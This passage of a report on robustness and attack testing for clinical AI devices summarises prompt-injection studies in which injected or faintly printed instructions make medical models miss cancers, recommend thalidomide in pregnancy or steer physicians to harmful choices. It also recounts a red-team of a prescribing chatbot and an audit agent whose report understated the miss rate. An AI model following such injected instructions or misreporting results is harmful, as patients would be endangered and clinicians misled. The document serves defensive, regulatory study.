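A language model receives its task and the material for that task through the same channel, so it can follow a sentence in the material as if it were an instruction. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2025) gives the example of a line in a patient's notes instructing the model to add a false diagnosis to its summary. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, prompt injection is often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for products that search for documents or take actions.

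Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested four models that accept images and text. They used images of 18 patients with confirmed cancer and added an instruction to describe the organ as healthy. They either put the instruction in the accompanying text or wrote it on the image in letters so faint or small that a person could easily overlook them.

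| Cancers missed | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attack raised the miss rate by 61 percentage points for pathology slides and by 32 for ultrasound, but the test included only three patients for each type of image. Telling the models to behave ethically cut the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28%. None of the defences worked on the other three models.

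*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on 100 surgical video clips. The models' tasks included spotting bleeding, polyps and forgotten sponges.

| Accuracy | No attack | Misleading text in the prompt | Misleading text in the video throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
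| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most robust, and its answers occasionally included a warning that the text didn't match the video. Asking models to reason step by step about bleeding improved Qwen's results but worsened GPT-o4-mini-high's. Text that imitated the labels on a surgical display also misled the models, though usually less than an obvious message did. This matters even without an attacker, because real surgical displays contain text, some of which may be out of date.

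*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt injection in conversations with patients. Three small commercial models gave the unsafe advice the attackers wanted in 102 of 108 attacked conversations, compared with 4 of 108 ordinary ones. The study also tested whether attacks could make three larger models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The attacks succeeded in all five attempts with GPT-5, all five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With only five attempts per model, a true success rate of about 50% could still produce five successes.

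None of these experiments included the newest models, such as Gemini 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than its predecessor on surgical video but failed every thalidomide test, so a maker shouldn't assume a newer model solves the problem.

Outsiders can influence a model without hiding anything. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) tested 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. Drug companies have an obvious motive to place such text where a model will read it, and doing so is often lawful.

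### A chatbot that renews prescriptions

The dispute over Doctronic, a health technology start-up, is the closest public example of a patient's attack on a clinical product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allowed the company to run a pilot in which AI would handle routine, guideline-based prescription renewals.

Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, then manipulated Doctronic's chatbot with fairly simple methods. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the chatbot tripled a dose of the opioid OxyContin, spread conspiracy theories about vaccines and recommended methamphetamine as a treatment. Mindgard said it had alerted Doctronic in January and that the flaws were still there in March.

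Doctronic and the state replied that Mindgard had tested the public chatbot, not the more heavily protected system in the pilot (The Next Web, 2026). Doctronic also told MedCity News (2026) that unsafe text doesn't authorise a prescription. The pilot doesn't let the AI issue new prescriptions, renew controlled drugs or change a treatment plan.

These limits are a good answer to the OxyContin example, because a patient couldn't have obtained the drug this way even if the model had agreed. But they don't show that the pilot system resists manipulation involving the drugs it can renew. For that, a regulator would need results from test attacks on the version patients will use, with its real permissions.

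### The sceptical case

To make the hypothetical X-ray device miss a collapsed lung, an attacker usually has to control the image after the machine takes it and before it reaches the model. Someone with that much control could instead replace the X-ray with a healthy person's, edit the radiologist's report, or delete the device's flag. None of these requires knowledge of machine learning, and the first two would work in a hospital without AI.

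Swapping the image for a healthy person's X-ray would also do more damage than a faint pixel change, because it could fool the radiologist as well as the model. After a pixel change that fools the model, the radiologist can still see the collapsed lung. A criminal who wants money can instead lock the hospital's files and demand a ransom, which has worked many times.

Much of the research is open to the same objection. Rahi and colleagues note that researchers have based threat models for clinical AI mainly on laboratory demonstrations. In the thalidomide test, Lee, Jun and colleagues assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser changed the question before it reached the model. Code with that much control could probably change the answer on the patient's screen instead, and even a perfectly robust model would not protect against that.

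Defences can also harm patients. In a small study of skin images by Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, adversarial training cut the success of attacks by 58% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 12%. Gerhart and Iyangar call for mandatory attack tests, but concede that real attackers often face more constraints than those in their study.

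Even a much smaller loss could outweigh the benefit. In a hospital group with 2,000 collapsed lungs to detect each year, a defence that lowered the X-ray device's sensitivity from 90% to 88% would make it miss 40 more a year. To be worth it, the defence would have to stop at least 40 attacks a year, if each attack did as much harm as a missed collapsed lung.

### Where the objection fails

The sceptical argument is strong when the attacker is an intruder, but weaker when the attacker supplies the input legitimately, as a fraudulent biller does. Finlayson and colleagues answer that swapping images is riskier for a biller than it sounds, because retinal photographs, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could check whether a new image matches the patient's earlier ones or has been submitted before, but a faint pixel change would pass both checks.

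This answer is only partly convincing. A fraudster could use a generative model to add signs of disease to the patient's own image. The result might also pass an identity check and could fool a human reviewer. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that imaging machines store a hash of each picture as they take it, which would expose both kinds of alteration but not a patch on the lens.

The fraud argument also depends on insurers using models to verify diagnoses. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) reports online complaints that insurers use AI to reject requests for treatment, but these complaints reflect users' beliefs and don't concern the checking of scans. Software that only decides payments may not be a medical device, so a stricter FDA test might not apply to it. The threat matters to device regulators mainly when a clinical device's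 result is also used as evidence for payment.

Shared models also weaken the objection. Many developers start from the same few public designs, so an attacker can develop an attack on a copy, as Finlayson and colleagues did. The attacker then doesn't need access to the deployed model, but still needs access to the image. Someone who tampers with the shared model itself doesn't need access to any hospital.

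The objection fails most clearly for language models that read text from outsiders. A patient can write a message, another clinic can send a letter, and a company can publish a web page. None of them controls the hospital's records, so they can't swap an image or edit a report. But instructions hidden in their text may give them influence they could not easily get another way.

Clinicians may not catch a bad recommendation from an AI. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 225 physicians who worked through anonymised cases in their own field. When the researchers secretly instructed the AI to steer the physicians towards harmful options, they chose them in 49% of decisions, compared with 2% when it steered them towards correct ones. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with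 the hostile AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it.

The researchers controlled the AI's instructions for the whole conversation, while a line in a referral letter would normally give an attacker less control. The cases were also simulated. The result is still strong evidence that a physician's approval is not sufficient protection. It applies less to the X-ray device, which simply flags an image that the radiologist can examine independently.

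### No confirmed attack so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone manipulating a deployed clinical AI model to harm a patient or commit fraud. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, has an entry on medical prompt injection, but the entry contains Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), a news story about an experiment. Mindgard's work on Doctronic was also a test.

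The confirmed incidents mostly involve stolen or exposed data. Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded their data to an AI tool that the organization had not approved (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). Lewis (2026), in *AI is on both sides of the firewall*, likewise describes the danger to hospitals as one of data risks and intrusions.

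The lack of known cases is some evidence that manipulating models is not an easy way to make money. Hospitals have had image-reading AI for years and criminals attack hospitals constantly, so someone would probably have been caught by now. The lack of cases is weaker evidence about harm to individual patients, because hospitals would probably mistake an attack for an ordinary error. Language models that read outside text have not been in use long enough for the lack of cases to show much.

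Some health organisations are preparing for attacks anyway. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that in November 2025 a cybersecurity group of the Health Sector Coordinating Council, which represents more than 400 organisations, named model poisoning and adversarial attacks as threats to AI-enabled devices. The warning reflects expert concern and laboratory results rather than a documented attack.

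### Where an attack test is proportionate

Tamponi and colleagues note that protection from attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but not necessarily for an epidemiologist's forecast of how a virus will spread. The need for protection also varies among medical devices. Testing for attacks makes the most sense when someone outside the hospital's control can supply the input, would gain from a wrong output, and could cause harm before anyone independently checks that output.

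| Device type | Realistic attacker | Proportionate demand |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads letters, records, images or web pages from outside | Anyone who can supply the material | Attack test before release |
| Chatbot that can prescribe or renew drugs | Patients | Attack test of the version patients will use |
| Image software whose result triggers a payment, or that works without a clinician | Clinics, insurers or trial sponsors | Attack test, plus a check that images are genuine |
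| Image software whose inputs stay inside a hospital, with a radiologist reading every image | An intruder who has easier options | Network security and image checks; an attack test is usually optional |
| Device built on public data or a shared model | Whoever supplied the data or model | Proof of where they came from, in addition to any test above |

The hypothetical X-ray device belongs in the fourth row. Its maker would do more for patients by spending the money on images from portable machines. If an insurer started paying for treatment based on the device's flag alone, the device would move to the third row without any change to its software. Regulators should therefore ask for a new threat model whenever the intended use changes, including any change in who gets paid because of the output.

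Most of the image devices on the FDA's list probably belong in the fourth row too, so requiring pixel-attack tests for every device would mainly affect products with little realistic exposure to such attacks. The products in the first two rows are mostly generative, so the FDA may still have time to require attack tests before the first generative product reaches patients as a cleared device.

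## Which tests could count for devices with fixed outputs

Almost every AI-enabled device on the FDA's list gives a fixed kind of output, such as a flag, a disease category or a measurement. A tester can mark each answer right or wrong, or calculate how far a measurement is from the true value. Researchers have proposed many robustness tests for such devices, but a good score on some of them would be weak evidence of how patients will fare.

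### What makes a test credible

A robustness test deserves weight in a regulatory decision if it meets six criteria:

- it reproduces conditions that fall within the device's intended use;
- devices that do well on it also tend to do well in hospitals;
- someone who repeats it gets nearly the same result;
- the maker fixed the acceptance criterion before running it;
- the maker has not seen the test data;
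- a reviewer can check the result from the device's individual answers, not just a summary.

Public benchmarks usually don't count as tests on unseen data, because a maker can keep adjusting its model until the score improves. Garcia and Badano (2024), two scientists from the FDA's laboratories, call this "train-to-the-test overfitting" in *Regulatory Science Challenges for Generative AI Applications in Medical Devices*.

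Whether a test result can be repeated depends on how the maker trained the model as well as on the test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training. The models scored alike on ordinary tests but differently on stress tests, including in medical imaging. A stress-test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, and a maker that retrains its device under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) should run the test again.

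A maker can derive its acceptance criterion from the intended use. DxGoals, a free program in FDA's *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog*, calculates targets for sensitivity and specificity from the probability of disease before and after the test. For a positive result, the relationship is

sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = odds of disease after a flag ÷ odds of disease before it.

Suppose 1 in 10 patients has a collapsed lung, and radiologists want at least half of a device's flags to be right. A flag must then raise the odds of a collapsed lung from 1 to 9 to at least 1 to 1, so the device's likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by the false positive rate) must be at least 9. A hypothetical X-ray device with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a ratio of exactly 9. In a clinic where 1 in 100 patients has a collapsed lung, the ratio must be at least 99, so a device with the same sensitivity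 would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

### How many trials a result represents

If a device makes no error of a certain kind in 3,000 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate of that error is about 1 in 1,000. This estimate uses the rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, where p is the error rate at which a device would have only a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 trials without that error. A single error would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000.

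The trials must be independent. A tester could produce 3,000 images by making 100 noisy copies of each of 30 X-rays. If the device treats all copies of an X-ray alike, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 1 in 10.

Scans made up of many slices raise the same problem. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra-Bearing NCCT Slice Classification* (Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou, 2026) tested stroke software on 809 slices from only ten patients. To account for this, it resampled whole patients when calculating confidence intervals for its new models. Reviewers should expect device makers to do the same.

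### Sealed images from new hospitals

External validation is most convincing when someone other than the maker holds the test images. A regulator, a hospital network or a testing company could collect X-rays, keep them from the maker, and run the finished software on them. Because the X-rays come from real patients, the tester doesn't have to assume that artificially altered images resemble those from a new hospital.

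A reliable test requires labelled images. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the performance of chest X-ray models varies widely between institutions, and that nobody can know how well a model will perform at a new one without labels from there.

The results should include the spread between hospitals as well as the average. Suppose a device has a mean sensitivity of 88%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between hospitals. If sensitivity is normally distributed across hospitals, about 1 in 44 would fall below 80%. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 8 points, about 1 in 6 would. An acceptance criterion could therefore limit the estimated share of hospitals below a stated sensitivity.

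Measuring the spread takes more hospitals than measuring the average. The table assumes that a tester has measured a standard deviation of 4 points and has enough patients at each site to ignore chance variation within that site.

| Hospitals tested | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 to 25 points |
| 10 | 3 to 7 points |
| 20 | 3 to 6 points |

Testing a device at three hospitals, the minimum the FDA suggests, can show that its reported average performance is inflated, but shows almost nothing about how much performance varies between hospitals. Ten hospitals would be a more useful minimum for a widely sold device.

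Each hospital also has to supply enough patients with the disease. With 30 cases per hospital, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points, which is larger than the real differences in this example. With 140 cases, it would produce 2.7 points, which an analyst can subtract fairly well. Ten hospitals would then supply 1,400 cases of collapsed lung. These can come from stored records, but the collectors should include every eligible case from a set period, or they may collect mostly obvious ones.

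Few hospitals could supply 140 cases in every subgroup. To estimate sensitivity on portable machines, for instance, a tester can combine patients from all ten sites, as long as no single hospital supplies most of the patients.

Sealed images become less useful when makers can try again. If passing requires the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to lie above the pass mark, a device whose true sensitivity is exactly at the mark has about a 2.5% chance of passing. A maker that submitted 20 such versions would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once if the results were unrelated. The chance would be lower for similar versions, but whoever holds the images should still limit attempts, record every one, and replace the images regularly.

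### Measurement devices and matched scanners

For a device that produces a number, the tester needs to know how large the errors are for individual patients. In the earlier ejection fraction example, the limits of 11 points too low and 13 points too high are estimates. The standard error of each limit is roughly the standard deviation (6 points) × √(3/n), where n is the number of patients. With 100 patients, each limit is uncertain by about 2 points either way (two standard errors), and with 400 by about 1 point.

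A tester can check whether a new scanner changes the measurements by examining the same patients on both the old and new scanners. If the differences between paired measurements have a standard deviation of 3 points, measuring the average shift to within 1 point takes (1.96 × 3 ÷ 1)², or about 35 patients. Using different patients for each scanner would require about 277 per scanner, because the errors vary more between patients than within one.

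Matched tests are easiest in pathology, where a laboratory can scan one glass slide many times. *SCORPION* (2025) provides images of the same tissue from five scanners. Another public collection, PLISM, covers 46 types of human tissue in every combination of 13 stains and seven scanners, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026).

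The same paper cites a controlled study that scanned identical slides on different scanners. The AUROC stayed largely stable, but the scanner affected calibration, which is how well a predicted probability matches the share of patients who have the disease. Matched tests should therefore report how many patients cross the cut-off when only the scanner changes.

Radiologists can't justify giving patients a second dose of X-rays just to test software. They can instead test it on phantoms, which are physical or digital stand-ins for the body, but a phantom includes only the anatomy and disease built into it.

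### Image-quality stress tests

A stress test for the X-ray device would add noise, blur or compression to stored images in measured steps, then report sensitivity and specificity at each step, using the usual cut-off. *MedMNIST-C* (2024) provides such tests for 12 datasets and nine types of medical imaging, with changes suited to each type and several levels of severity. *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* (2023) applied five changes at six levels to chest X-rays and skin images, and recommends that such tests become standard practice in clinical validation.

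MedMNIST-C is a useful model for designing a test, but a maker couldn't rely on a device's MedMNIST-C score alone. The images have low resolution, as *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out, and the faint edge of a collapsed lung might not be visible in them. That paper offers an alternative that applies seven changes to high-resolution images. A regulator would still want the test to use the maker's own image format and the conditions of the device's intended use.

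The severity levels need a clinical justification. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022) showed experts 135 altered images from each of two pathology datasets in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*. The experts thought 127 images from the first dataset and 130 from the second were likely to occur in reality, and could still recognise the correct answer in 118 and 127 respectively. Makers could run the same check. If experts can no longer read an image, the device should refuse it, and a wrong answer at that level is weak evidence about robustness to ordinary conditions.

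An average over all severity levels can hide the failures that matter. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve pathology models with eleven changes and averaged the AUROC over increasing levels of severity. A device that scores 0.95 on the milder half of the levels and 0.55 on the rest would average 0.75, the same as a device that scores 0.75 throughout. But the first device might be safe in a hospital with good equipment, where the second would still be mediocre.

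Yajnik and colleagues also searched for the most harmful version of each change within a limit. This explains why averages were only about 0.4 to 0.6, at or near chance, for noise, brightness and compression, but 0.8 to 1.0 for rotation, blur, cropping and zoom. Random noise would probably have done less damage. A report should state whether the tester searched for the most harmful changes or applied random ones, because the two methods measure different things.

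Small samples can also make a pass or a failure unreliable. Suppose a device passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the sensitivity lost to noise is at most 5 points. Among 140 collapsed lungs, noise makes the device miss 6 that it had found and find 2 that it had missed. The net loss is 2.9 points, but the interval extends to 6.8, so the device fails. With four times as many cases and the same proportions, the interval would extend only to 4.8 and the device would pass.

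### Whether stress tests predict results at new hospitals

The most direct medical evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained neural networks to classify cells from cervical cancer screening, then tested them on images from more than six hospitals that had supplied no training or validation data. A correlation of 1 would mean that errors on one test perfectly predicted errors on the other, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

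| Test used for prediction | Correlation with errors at the new hospitals |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images from the original hospitals | −0.02 |
| The same images with nine types of artificial change | 0.45 |

Adding the changes made a useless predictor modestly useful. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about 20% of the variation in errors at the new hospitals. With only 30 data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The improvement on a second dataset, of lymph node tissue, was smaller, from 0.37 to 0.51.

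Research outside medicine gives conflicting answers. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found a very strong correlation between robustness to artificial and real changes in street scenes, and concluded that artificial changes can substitute for real ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that models often respond differently to artificial and natural shifts. According to *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), a carefully selected set of artificial changes predicts robustness to natural shifts better than the usual sets do.

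The results probably conflict because some artificial changes resemble real ones more closely than others. Simulated fog is much like real fog, but adding noise to an X-ray doesn't reproduce differences in patients' ages or the severity of their disease. Training data matters too. *Noise Injection* (2025) found that training on noisy chest X-rays helped models handle images from unfamiliar sources, but helped less when the training sources differed more from one another.

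Even a simulation of a single cause can be incomplete. Ghosal and colleagues added noise to head scans, but warn that their method doesn't reproduce a real low-dose or portable scanner. An existing model ranked the noisy slices fairly well, but at a cut-off of 0.5 it found at most 12.8% of those with stroke damage. Cleaning up the images first lowered the figure to zero. Performance also carried over poorly to a second dataset of 52 patients.

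Stress tests are a good way to find specific weaknesses cheaply and compare versions of a device, but passing them doesn't justify skipping a test at new hospitals.

### The FDA's own tools and synthetic patients

The FDA's laboratories publish regulatory science tools, which are software, datasets and laboratory methods that makers can use voluntarily. Besides DxGoals, they include tools for checking calibration and for comparing a device's outline of an organ with outlines drawn by several experts. The FDA warns that it hasn't qualified the tools or evaluated whether they suit any specific use, so a maker still has to justify its choice to reviewers.

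FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* includes M-SYNTH, a set of 45,000 computer-generated mammograms. It has 300 images for each of 150 combinations of breast density, radiation dose, and the size and density of the tumour-like mass. Doses go down to 20% of the recommended level. A tester can change only the dose, which would be very hard to do with real patients.

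The FDA checked M-SYNTH by training models on real or synthetic images and testing them on the synthetic ones. Models trained on real images generally did worse, but most comparisons came out as expected, with larger masses easier to find and masses in dense breasts harder. M-SYNTH can therefore help show whether a device gets worse as the dose falls, but not what its sensitivity will be in a clinic. It also contains no clusters of microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer, so a device that missed every cluster could still do well on the test. The FDA's newer set, T-SYNTH, adds three-dimensional breast images but, like M-SYNTH, cannot fully replace patient data.

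*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes three risks of synthetic data. The generator may omit clinically important variation, artefacts in the images may reveal the answer, and the process that created the data may influence how researchers mark the results. The review recommends using independent groups of real patients for the final evaluation.

Another FDA tool, DRAGen, addresses groups of patients missing from the test data. It creates virtual samples from existing images and records which answer the model tends to give. In the FDA's simulation study, that answer indicated which kind of error the model made most often on patients to whom it generalised poorly. If the X-ray device tended to answer "no collapsed lung", its maker would have reason to worry about missed cases in groups it wasn't tested on. But the tool works only for image models with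 two possible answers, and the FDA doesn't yet know how many images the tool needs for a reliable result.

### Refusing unsuitable images

A device can avoid some errors by recognising images it was never meant to read. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) tested this on a chest X-ray model, using images from three other collections, including X-rays of bones and joints. A detector trained with ordinary photographs as examples of unsuitable images reached an AUROC above 0.96 on all three. Training it with X-rays from one of those collections helped less, except on images from that collection. A maker could therefore get an inflated result by testing a detector on the same kind of unsuitable images used to train it.

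A detector that screens for unfamiliar images can easily reject a knee X-ray sent to a device trained on chest X-rays. A chest X-ray from an unfamiliar portable machine is harder to judge, because it looks much more like the training images and may also be perfectly readable. The detector might therefore accept images on which the device fails and reject others on which it works.

The report should give the share of unsuitable images the device refuses and the share of suitable ones it refuses. Suppose a hospital group takes 200,000 chest X-rays a year, and staff also send the device 200 images of other body parts in error. A detector that refuses 95% of unsuitable images and 5% of suitable ones would refuse 190 of the unsuitable images, but also 10,000 suitable chest X-rays. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the patients whose suitable X-rays are refused.

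### Worst-case accuracy under attack

In the earlier example of an attack test, the X-ray device's sensitivity fell from 90% to 54% when each pixel could change by up to 1% of the brightness range. This result is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a better search might find harmful changes that the first missed, so a weak attack can make a fragile device look robust. *RRISE* (2026) notes that defences tested only by experiment remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which are designed around the specific defence. A credible report would name the attack software, its settings, the limit and the tester's access to the model, and would include the results of an independent team's attempt to defeat the defence.

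The limit should follow from the threat model. If a dishonest clinic could submit edited photographs, the tester should also try visible patches and convincing fake signs of disease. If a device has no realistic attacker, an adversarial test does not meet the relevance criterion, even if it is repeatable.

### Mathematical guarantees

Randomised smoothing is a method for proving that no change below a certain size can alter the answer for a particular image. The developer adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the model on each copy, and uses the most common answer. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition that a small change to the original image hardly changes the collection of noisy copies, so it can't easily change the most common answer.

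For a device with two possible answers, the size of the guarantee is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and p is the probability that the device gives the majority answer for a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The radius R limits the total change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

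Suppose σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. Spreading a change of this size evenly over a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels means dividing it by the square root of the number of pixels, which is 224. The guarantee therefore covers a change of about 0.26% of the brightness range per pixel. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 shades of grey, each about 0.39% apart, so the guarantee doesn't cover changing every pixel by one shade.

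It also leaves out most of what changes between hospitals. Brightening the whole image by 1% of the range changes it by a total of 0.01 × 224, or 2.24, nearly four times the radius. A rotation or a new scanner would usually change the image much more.

Nobody can observe p directly, so the tester estimates it from the copies and uses the lower end of a confidence interval. Researchers have used up to 100,000 copies per image, and *RRISE* puts the processor time at more than 1,500 hours for 50,000 images. At that rate, a test set of 1,000 X-rays would take about 30 hours, which is feasible for a maker. But the guarantee applies only to the version of the device that takes a vote, so the hospital's software would have to process many noisy copies of every patient's X-ray too. If it used 100 copies and they all agreed, the radius could be at most about 0.47 at 95% confidence.

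The guarantee also covers only whether the answer can change, so a device that always answered "no collapsed lung" would meet it while missing every case. Researchers often report the average radius, counting wrong answers as zero, a practice that *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) criticises. A device with a radius of 1 on half its images and 0 on the rest has the same average as one with a radius of 0.5 on every image. A regulator would learn more from the share of collapsed lungs that the device finds and keeps finding under every change up to a stated size.

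### Whether robustness to attacks carries over

If resistance to attacks also protected a device from new scanners, one test could cover both. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think it might. The paper studies nonrobust features, which are patterns that help a model predict correctly but mean nothing to a person and change easily under tiny alterations.

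To isolate these patterns, the team altered training images slightly so that a model mistook each one for a randomly chosen category. They then labelled each image with that wrong category and trained a new model on them. To a radiologist, the images would have looked unchanged but mislabelled. The new model still classified ordinary tissue images correctly 59% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, so it must have learned from the fragile patterns.

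Mouton and colleagues also trained models to resist attacks and tested them on altered images from MedMNIST-C. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of each category's accuracy, for two of the five datasets.

| | Ordinary training | Training against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue images, unaltered | 89% | 76% |
| Tissue images, with noise, blur and similar changes | 25% | 46% |
| Retinal scans, unaltered | 83% | 73% |
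| Retinal scans, with noise, blur and similar changes | 28% | 61% |

Mouton and colleagues found that training models against attacks improved results on altered images in four of five datasets, all but the chest X-rays for pneumonia. It reduced accuracy on unaltered images in all five, by 2 to 12 points. Under attack, the ordinary models were almost never right, while those trained against attacks were 57% to 74% accurate. But the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and the changes were artificial. The study also didn't train the ordinary models on noisy or blurred images, which might have achieved much of the same improvement with less computation.

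By contrast, *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) showed in a simplified mathematical setting that training against attacks can make a model rely more on misleading cues. This could happen with the X-ray device. A faint pixel change obscures the thin edge of a collapsed lung more easily than a bright metal marker beside the patient, so training against faint changes might teach the model to rely on the marker. The model would then do worse at a hospital that uses markers differently.

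A maker can try to train a model to withstand both attacks and shifts in the data. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained models on attacked images and images altered in other ways, which improved both kinds of robustness on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound. However, they tested mainly changes in contrast, not images from new hospitals. They also warn that a model may withstand one kind of change but not the other, so regulators shouldn't accept an attack test as a substitute for external validation, or the reverse.

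### Looking for errors that nobody listed

All these tests check for failures that someone has thought of, at least in outline. An exploratory audit instead starts with the device and searches for conditions in which it does badly. A language model can do this search. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) introduces ModelAuditor, a program that prompts users to say where they plan to deploy a device, picks relevant image changes from a catalogue of 22, and runs the tests. An audit takes about ten minutes and costs less than 50 cents.

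Kuhn and Buettner tried this audit on a prize-winning melanoma classifier for planned use in rural clinics with smartphone cameras. Modest changes in brightness lowered sensitivity from 59% to 47%. On a separate set of skin photographs, the classifier's AUROC was more than 15% lower. This drop is consistent with the audit result, but those photographs also differed in framing and background, so they don't confirm that lighting was the cause.

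The audit's written report also seriously understated how many melanomas the classifier would miss under typical clinic lighting. It gave users the figure as "every third melanoma," but a sensitivity of 47% means missing more than half. A reviewer who read only the summary would have underestimated the danger.

ModelAuditor can find combinations of device and condition that a maker overlooked, but it can't find failures that the simulated changes in its catalogue don't produce. For instance, no change in brightness would reveal a marker on the wrong lung. Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that simulated changes can never be exhaustive.

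Another approach is to have software group similar images, so nobody has to name how the groups differ. Yajnik and colleagues did this, then trained a classifier on most of the groups and tested it on the one left out. Average AUROC was lower than with a random split, by 0.02 on one dataset and 0.23 on another, though some patients in the second dataset had appeared in both the training and test data, which inflated its original score. A maker could look through the group with the worst result to find out what its images have in common.

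The broadest check is for clinicians to examine complete outputs, including markers and measurements, for a random sample of patients. If they review 3,000 outputs and find no harmful error outside the maker's risk analysis, the combined rate of such errors is probably below 1 in 1,000. The check covers errors nobody predicted, provided clinicians would recognise them and future patients resemble the sample. A hospital group that takes 200,000 X-rays a year could still have up to 200 such errors annually. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 reviews, also without such an error, which few makers could afford before release.

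### Which tests are ready

The ranking is for devices that are already on the market or close to it. "Ready" means a regulator could require the test now and use the result in its decision.

| Test | Rank | Main condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed images from new hospitals, with results for each site and subgroup | Ready | About ten sites to measure the spread; a limit on attempts |
| Same patients, slides or phantoms on several machines | Ready | Must report changes of category or measurement, not just AUROC |
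| Clinicians' review of a random sample of complete outputs | Ready | Rules out only fairly common errors |
| Noise, blur and compression tests | Usable with conditions | Experts can still read the images; no substitute for new hospitals |
| Refusal of unsuitable images | Usable with conditions | Report both kinds of mistake; test on unfamiliar types of image |
| Worst-case accuracy under attack | Usable with conditions | A realistic attacker; a strong, named attack and an independent team |
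| Synthetic patients such as M-SYNTH | Usable with conditions | For comparing conditions, not estimating accuracy in clinics |
| Exploratory audit by software | Usable with conditions | For finding hazards to test; a clean result is not a pass |
| DRAGen's prediction of error types | Research only | Nobody knows how many images it needs |
| Guarantees from randomised smoothing | Research only | Cover changes much smaller than those between hospitals |

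## Which tests could count for generative devices

Testing a device with fixed outputs requires that a tester can mark each answer right or wrong and that the device gives the same answer to the same input. Generative AI devices can fail both conditions. The example in this section is a second invented product, a triage chatbot. Patients describe their symptoms in their own words, and the chatbot tells them to call an ambulance, see a doctor within days or stay at home, and explains why.

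### Why an ordinary accuracy study falls short

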